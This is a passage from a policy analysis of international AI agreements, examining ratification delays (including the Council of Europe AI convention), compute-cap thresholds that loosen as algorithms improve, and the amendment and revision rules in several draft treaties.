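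Whether a late amendment does harm therefore depends on how far the cap was set below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. If that amount is 10^26 FLOP using the methods available at adoption, a cap of 10^24 has a 100-fold safety margin, which lasts 2.6 years if methods improve 6x a year. An amendment that took as long as Kigali would enter into force shortly before the margin ran out. If models become dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, the same cap stops being safe as soon as methods improve. The formula gives 53x in both cases, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

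Societies can also adapt during the wait. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous when it is new, before anyone has used a similar model to fix those flaws. Two years later, the same capability might do less damage. Adaptation works less well against biological weapons, because a defence may take years to develop even after researchers know what it should be.

On the other hand, one dangerous model trained during the wait could defeat the purpose of the cap. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. The files for the leading downloadable models total about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies were left. The amended cap would prevent further training runs once it entered into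 force, but it would not remove such a model.

### The Council of Europe convention

One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and its progress can be timed. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

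The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

| Event | Date | Days since adoption |
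|---|---|---:|
| The Council of Europe adopts the text | 17 May 2024 | 0 |
| The convention opens for signature, and ten parties sign | 5 September 2024 | 111 |
| The European Union ratifies | 15 May 2026 | 728 |
| Albania becomes the 21st signatory | 15 June 2026 | 759 |
| The wait equals Kigali's | 3 August 2026 | 808 |
| The EU is still the only party | 23 October 2026 | 889 |

The adoption date comes from CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the dates for the EU and Albania come from Council of Europe notices (2026). The latest status comes from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which showed one ratification and no date of entry into force in late October 2026.

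The convention is not in force and needs four more ratifications. Even if four signatories had ratified it on 23 October, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest, 990 days after its adoption. The wait is already about seven years if counted from the start of preparatory work, which the Council of Europe dates to 2019.

The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as only one of the five the treaty needs. It doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and at least three of them must ratify unless other members join. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed, but only one of their ratifications can count towards the five.

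The EU could move first because it already had detailed legislation. When it ratified, it declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to suggest two explanations for the other signatories' delay. Ratification may require parliamentary approval, agreement between ministries and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the convention was in force, because its interpretations could gradually limit their freedom to regulate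 AI. Both explanations are plausible but not established, since neither comes from the governments themselves.

This is a single case, and it involves a new treaty rather than an amendment, but its threshold of five ratifications is very low. Each Montreal Protocol amendment received twenty ratifications in less time than the convention has taken to receive one. The subject of AI evidently hasn't made governments ratify any faster so far, although they might move faster on a treaty to prevent an imminent danger than on one about general principles.

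The delay has done little to make the convention's text obsolete. The Council of Europe deliberately kept it "technology-neutral", so duties such as transparency and accountability apply to a 2026 model as well as to a 2024 one. A compute cap would have become outdated much faster. The Council adopted the convention four days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and by 23 October 2026 a cap set at adoption would have been off by a factor of about 14 at 3x growth a year, 78 at 6x, or 21,000 at 60x.

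## Choosing which provisions of an AI agreement can wait for ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention can wait years for ratification without becoming obsolete because its duties are general. An agreement that restrained AI development would also contain numbers and technical lists, and states don't have to change every provision by the same procedure. How long a change can wait depends on how quickly the provision goes out of date and how much harm the old version does in the meantime.

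The harm matters most when nobody can undo it. Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each. They could recover from a trick that defeats chip monitoring, or from a state's refusal to accept inspections. Losing track of existing chips would be hard to reverse, and algorithmic progress or the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

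The table applies both tests. Its ratings are judgements, and they cover the wait for a change to a provision, not the wait for the original agreement.

| Provision | How it goes out of date | Harm from the old version | Two-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hardly at all | Small | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Membership and voting rules | Slowly, as countries' importance in AI changes | Can block other changes | Tolerable | Risky |
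| Right to inspect | Slowly | Missed violations | Tolerable | Tolerable if the right is broad |
| Inspection methods | Within a few years | Missed violations or needless intrusion | Tolerable with a fallback | Too long |
| Compute threshold for reports or audits | Within a year or two | Too many reports, or too few | Awkward | Too long |
| Compute threshold for a ban | Within months | Possibly irreversible | Too long without a large safety margin | Too long |
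| List of restricted research | Suddenly | Possibly irreversible | Too long | Too long |

### Purpose, voting rules and inspections

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to develop artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition doesn't depend on how the AI is built, better algorithms don't make the promise obsolete.

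Voting rules should be slow to change, because a group that could rewrite them quickly could then rewrite everything else. But a bad voting rule can block the vote needed to fix it. If a country without a vote became a leading AI developer, ten years would be a long time to wait before giving it one.

The right to inspect also belongs in the ratified text, since it lets foreign officials into sites that a government may consider sensitive. Similarly, parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can make technical and administrative changes by a simplified procedure but must use the formal amendment process to change its rules on on-site inspections, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty is not in force, so these procedures remain untested.

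Inspection methods change faster than the right to inspect. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first, and think that secure monitoring devices built into chips are probably two to five years away. Their draft agreement lets a technical body update the methods. If inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. A delay in approving a better method can therefore leave chips idle, which is expensive for the owner but not dangerous.

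### Thresholds and research lists

States would probably want to revise a compute threshold even without algorithmic progress, because nobody knows the right number to set initially. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

The consequences of setting a threshold wrongly depend on what crossing it triggers. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, crossing the threshold leads to audits, and governments pause development only if the risks prove unacceptable. States can start with a low threshold to reduce the risk that dangerous models escape scrutiny, although one that is too low wastes auditors' time. They have less room to do this if the threshold triggers a ban, because every unnecessary reduction then forbids useful work.

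Research lists are harder to keep current because a single discovery can make them outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Once researchers have published such a method, adding it to a list of banned topics does little good.

Their draft partly avoids this problem by also listing what is allowed. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method is forbidden until officials add it. When officials fall behind, an approved list becomes too strict, whereas a list of bans becomes too lax, as with the nerve agents missing from the chemical weapons schedules. An approved list therefore suits a field where missing a dangerous method does more harm than delaying a harmless one. But it doesn't cover smaller training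 runs or stop anyone from publishing an idea.

### Three readings of the delays

The record of past amendments supports three different conclusions about how states should revise the fast-changing provisions.

An AI agreement must allow its numerical limits to be changed without ratification. Among the 26 amendments that needed ratification by more than two parties, the quickest took a year to enter into force. The compute threshold in a training ban can be off by a factor of two within eight months, so even an amendment that every government supported would come too late. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a vetoed Californian bill all already delegated the revision of compute thresholds to officials. One proposal they review would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is faster than even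 the Montreal Protocol's adjustments allow.

Another view is that delay reflects disagreement more than procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union took sixteen years to bring the Threshold Test Ban into force, but it entered into force 193 days after they signed a new verification protocol. Two thirds of the World Trade Organization's members accepted the customs agreement in 2.2 years, while an IAEA budget amendment with the same threshold has been pending for more than 25 years. Fast procedures still require agreement. Russia's objection added about eight months to the listing of novichoks, and the Montreal parties made no adjustments between 2007 and 2018. On this view, states would find a quick way to adopt a lower AI limit if they urgently wanted one, and would otherwise obstruct it under any procedure.

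Disagreement among states explains the delays of a decade or more better than the shorter ones. The United States took almost seven years after the Senate's approval to ratify the nuclear material amendment because it needed new criminal laws. Even popular amendments took about two years when they needed many ratifications, and agreement seems to reduce the delay to a few months only between two governments. Two years is too long for a ban with a thin safety margin, so such a ban needs a faster procedure even when states broadly agree.

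The third reading is that slow amendment protects a limit from governments that want to relax it under pressure. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that treaties that are hard to amend are also hard to weaken. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, has never been amended. Its parties instead adapt it through conferences every five years.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for lifting a limit on AI, whether or not the danger had passed. Requiring ratification would give opponents of a relaxation time to organise, and the process might outlast the government that proposed the change. Quick procedures offer less protection. The Montreal parties, for example, used an adjustment to add an exemption.

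### How an unchanged limit becomes looser

A slow procedure prevents a vote to raise a cap, but the cap still loosens as efficiency improves, which weakens the argument for slowness. If efficiency improves 6x a year, leaving a cap unchanged for fifteen months has about the same effect on what developers can build as voting to raise it tenfold.

A slow procedure also delays the correction of a cap that is too strict as much as one that is too lax, though the consequences are very different. If a cap is too strict, a developer can train the forbidden model once governments have corrected the number. The benefits lost in the meantime could be large, for example if AI would have sped up medical research. But under a cap that is too lax, someone may train a model that nobody can reliably delete. On Barnett's view of what is reversible, it makes sense to err on the side of strictness. A government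 that doubts the catastrophic risks but expects rapid economic growth from AI would weigh the two mistakes differently.

The more AI research advances, the more a fixed limit loosens by itself. If the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose worked almost perfectly, a slow amendment procedure would mainly prevent the limit from being relaxed, as the procedure's defenders intend. If research continued, openly or in secret, it would mostly delay necessary reductions in the limit.

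A slow amendment procedure also offers less protection when parties can withdraw. A government that can't get a limit raised can leave the agreement, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give parties time to respond to a rival outside the agreement. Under that rule, a government determined to exceed a limit would have to wait only four months, however slow the amendment procedure. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and the removal or disabling of the country's large chip clusters, so a government would give up much more by leaving.

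### Revision rules in the drafts

Scher and colleagues give most of the power to an Executive Council that decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General proposes changes to thresholds and methods, and any Council member can veto them.

Article III of the draft agreement lets the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research, without prior approval, if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. At 6x a year, efficiency improves by only about 16 per cent in thirty days, so ordinary progress would rarely justify using this power. It is better suited to a sudden discovery on the scale of the Transformer.

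The emergency clause doesn't require urgent changes to tighten a limit, although its reference to a security risk suggests that this is the aim. A government could argue that it needed a higher threshold to build defences against a rival. The draft is also inconsistent about whether the technical body can revise the categories of restricted research. The article on restricted research allows such revisions under Article III, but Article III omits that article from its list of those open to routine revision.

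If the Council does nothing, an emergency reduction lapses after thirty days, but an exemption stands. The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, even from the ban on large training runs, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. Exemptions are meant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a drafter worried about limits being loosened would probably reverse the two rules.

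Article XIV covers amendments to the main text, which take effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus, without ratification by any party. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The Council has two members, so this protects against one government that wants a higher limit but not against both. If American and Chinese companies persuaded their governments together, the two could weaken even the agreement's purpose without any other party's consent. A change to the purpose could therefore take effect much faster than it needs to.

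The Council must also hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues chose this interval because AI changes quickly, and they accept that it may need to be shorter. Between conferences, efficiency would improve 27-fold if it tripled each year, and 216-fold if it increased sixfold each year. The conference can therefore review the agreement's general direction, but it meets too rarely to keep the agreement's numbers current.

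The draft's provision for testing models trained within the permitted limits is a better source of current information. The technical body can use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. Without such evidence, officials might be able to change a number quickly but have no good reason to choose one value over another.

### The version published with the book

An earlier version of the draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. The introduction, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, calls the text illustrative and says its writers are not well versed in international law.

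The version of the agreement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thresholds but distributes power differently. Under Article III, all parties meet at least once a year with one vote each, elect the Executive Council and revise the annexes on the Council's recommendation. Under Article XIV, a majority of the Council can approve technical changes. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, but an amendment the Council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within ninety days.

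The ninety-day rule removes delays caused by busy parliaments, since governments don't have to do anything. But one rejection blocks the amendment for everyone, whereas an objection to a Basel annex exempts only the objecting party.

Majority voting also makes it easier to raise or lower thresholds. *Article IV* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires two thirds of the Council to exempt a particular activity, but a simple majority too small to pass an exemption could apparently raise the general threshold instead, which would permit far more. *Article X* likewise requires only a majority vote to change the limit of twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, whereas Scher and colleagues require consensus.

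### An expiring limit and a threshold set by experts

Finke considers when to end a limit. None of the eight arms control and environmental arrangements he examined set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He proposes an agreement that expires after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, and if they couldn't, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it.

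Finke's proposal differs from the other drafts mainly in what happens when governments disagree. The cap ends if they fail to agree on either conditions or an extension, whereas the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date, so deadlock preserves the old cap. Letting the cap expire protects governments from being bound by an agreement they no longer support, but gives a government that wants the cap gone a reason to delay. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to expire will use the time before then to prepare for rapid expansion.

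Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes could raise or lower it, change how officials calculate it and add other measures. The people who see the test results would therefore make the revisions. But the proposal sets no voting rule, and when they wrote it, China had no official national institute, only several organisations that together did similar work.

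| Proposal | Who revises the compute limit | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | The old limit stays |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Technical body, with a Council majority | The majority decides |
| Finke | Parties, by agreeing to conditions for raising it | The limit ends after five years unless extended |
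| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | No stated rule |

### Making tightening easier than loosening

None of these proposals clearly makes a limit easier to lower than to raise. An agreement could do this by letting a majority of parties lower the limit but requiring consensus, or even ratification, to raise it. Parties could then lower the limit fast enough to keep pace with improving algorithms, and the slower process for raising it would protect against hasty increases.

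Under such a rule, a government may vote against reductions it would otherwise accept because it fears it could never reverse them. Having each reduction expire after a set period, such as two years, would ease that fear. Countries without large AI companies could also vote for a lower cap without giving anything up themselves, and a country that was behind could use one to hold back the leader. The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol made it harder for countries with little at stake to impose limits on others, because a contested adjustment needed support from parties that accounted for at least half of consumption. The London Amendment replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. An AI agreement could adapt the original rule and require that the majority include countries with at least half of the world's AI computing power.

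The larger objection is that states won't sign away their right to consent. When the United Nations consulted governments on automatic entry into force, Australia and Mexico objected on constitutional grounds. Finke gives a practical reason to take the objection seriously, which is that governments' views of AI may change quickly, and they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control.

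In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on pesticide exemptions as enforceable American law, out of concern that doing so could give lawmaking power to an international body. A quick international decision may therefore still need domestic legislation to bind companies.

The objection applies to different countries under different drafts. Under the consensus rule in the paper by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China can be bound without its consent, but the other parties must accept whatever the two agree. The version published with the book lets any party block a change to the main text, but a majority of an elected Council could change the numbers even if the United States or China objected. The two countries would probably find this second version harder to accept.

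States have sometimes accepted such limits on their consent. The parties to the Montreal Protocol let a qualified majority bind them, and Finke notes that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept international inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. Both precedents suggest that states will give up some control when they consider the danger serious and know the limits of the power they are granting.

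Negotiators can limit how far a technical body may move the ban's compute threshold by putting a range in the ratified text. For example, the body could set the threshold anywhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while a higher cap would need ratification. Parliaments would then know the strictest and loosest limits they were approving. A hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes 2.6 years at the central rate, would use up this range, so the lower end might need to be below 10^22 FLOP.

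The text could also schedule reductions in advance, for example by dividing the cap by three every year. If efficiency improved 6x a year, the cap would be 4 times too high after two years, compared with 36 times without the reductions. If efficiency did not improve at all, the cap would be nine times stricter than intended. States would consent to the whole schedule when they ratified the agreement, as they do with the phase-outs in the Montreal Protocol, and would need a further decision only to depart from it.

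### Provisional application and fixed start dates

States can sometimes apply an amendment provisionally from the day they adopt it, before it is ratified. This would suit a lower cap if the few countries able to carry out the largest training runs all agreed. Each could make its promise conditional on the others' promises, so that none had to restrain its companies alone.

Provisional application can last a long time. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. But they had to follow much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could withdraw on sixty days' notice. An AI agreement applied on those terms might start promptly but leave inspectors without legal access to private data centres. Unless the states agree otherwise, a government can also end provisional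 application by announcing that it doesn't intend to join.

A fixed start date gives governments and companies time to prepare, but doesn't by itself shorten the wait. All four Montreal Protocol amendments before Kigali missed their target dates because ratifications arrived late. A date works reliably only if the amendment can take effect without ratifications, as under the International Health Regulations, where silence counts as consent. The drawback is that a government can be bound because it failed to object in time.

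A known start date also lets developers finish large training runs before a cap applies. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft therefore limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. This makes it harder to greatly improve models trained before the start date, but doesn't remove the capabilities they already have.

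If an amendment may enter into force late, its text can set limits by formula instead of as fixed numbers. A clause could set the cap at 10^24 FLOP if the amendment enters into force in the first year, a third of that if it does so in the second, and so on. A late amendment would then at least begin with a limit closer to the one its negotiators intended, unlike the Basel Ban, whose deadline had expired by the time it entered into force.

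### Arrangements that need no ratification

Governments can avoid ratification by making political commitments. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning this way, with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by confidential exchanges about important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Governments could take these steps while negotiating the binding agreement, and each side would gain experience of the other's reporting.

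Political commitments can also cover technical lists. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate export controls on nuclear technology. They revise the group's guidelines by consensus, and each government puts them into effect through its own laws. A similar group could maintain lists of AI chips or restricted research and update them without ratification, but each member would decide when and how strictly to enforce them.

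Another proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review adds an economic incentive. An international organisation would certify countries that met its AI safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Companies would have a reason to want their country certified even if no treaty required it. The incentive would be weak if a large market such as the United States or China stayed outside.

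A framework convention only partly avoids the delay of ratification, because it is still a treaty. It sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, so states can ratify a broad text before they agree on numbers. But each protocol needs its own ratifications. Putting a compute limit in a protocol would therefore only postpone the wait, which the parties could avoid by putting the limit in an annex that they can revise by decision.

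Without a binding agreement, a new government can drop its predecessor's commitment, and foreign inspectors have no treaty right to enter a data centre. States can also fail to agree on updates, as they have with the Vienna Document on military transparency. A political commitment is therefore better suited to notification and information sharing than to a ban. If a government stops sharing information, others are warned, but they might not learn that it has broken a ban until it has finished building a model.
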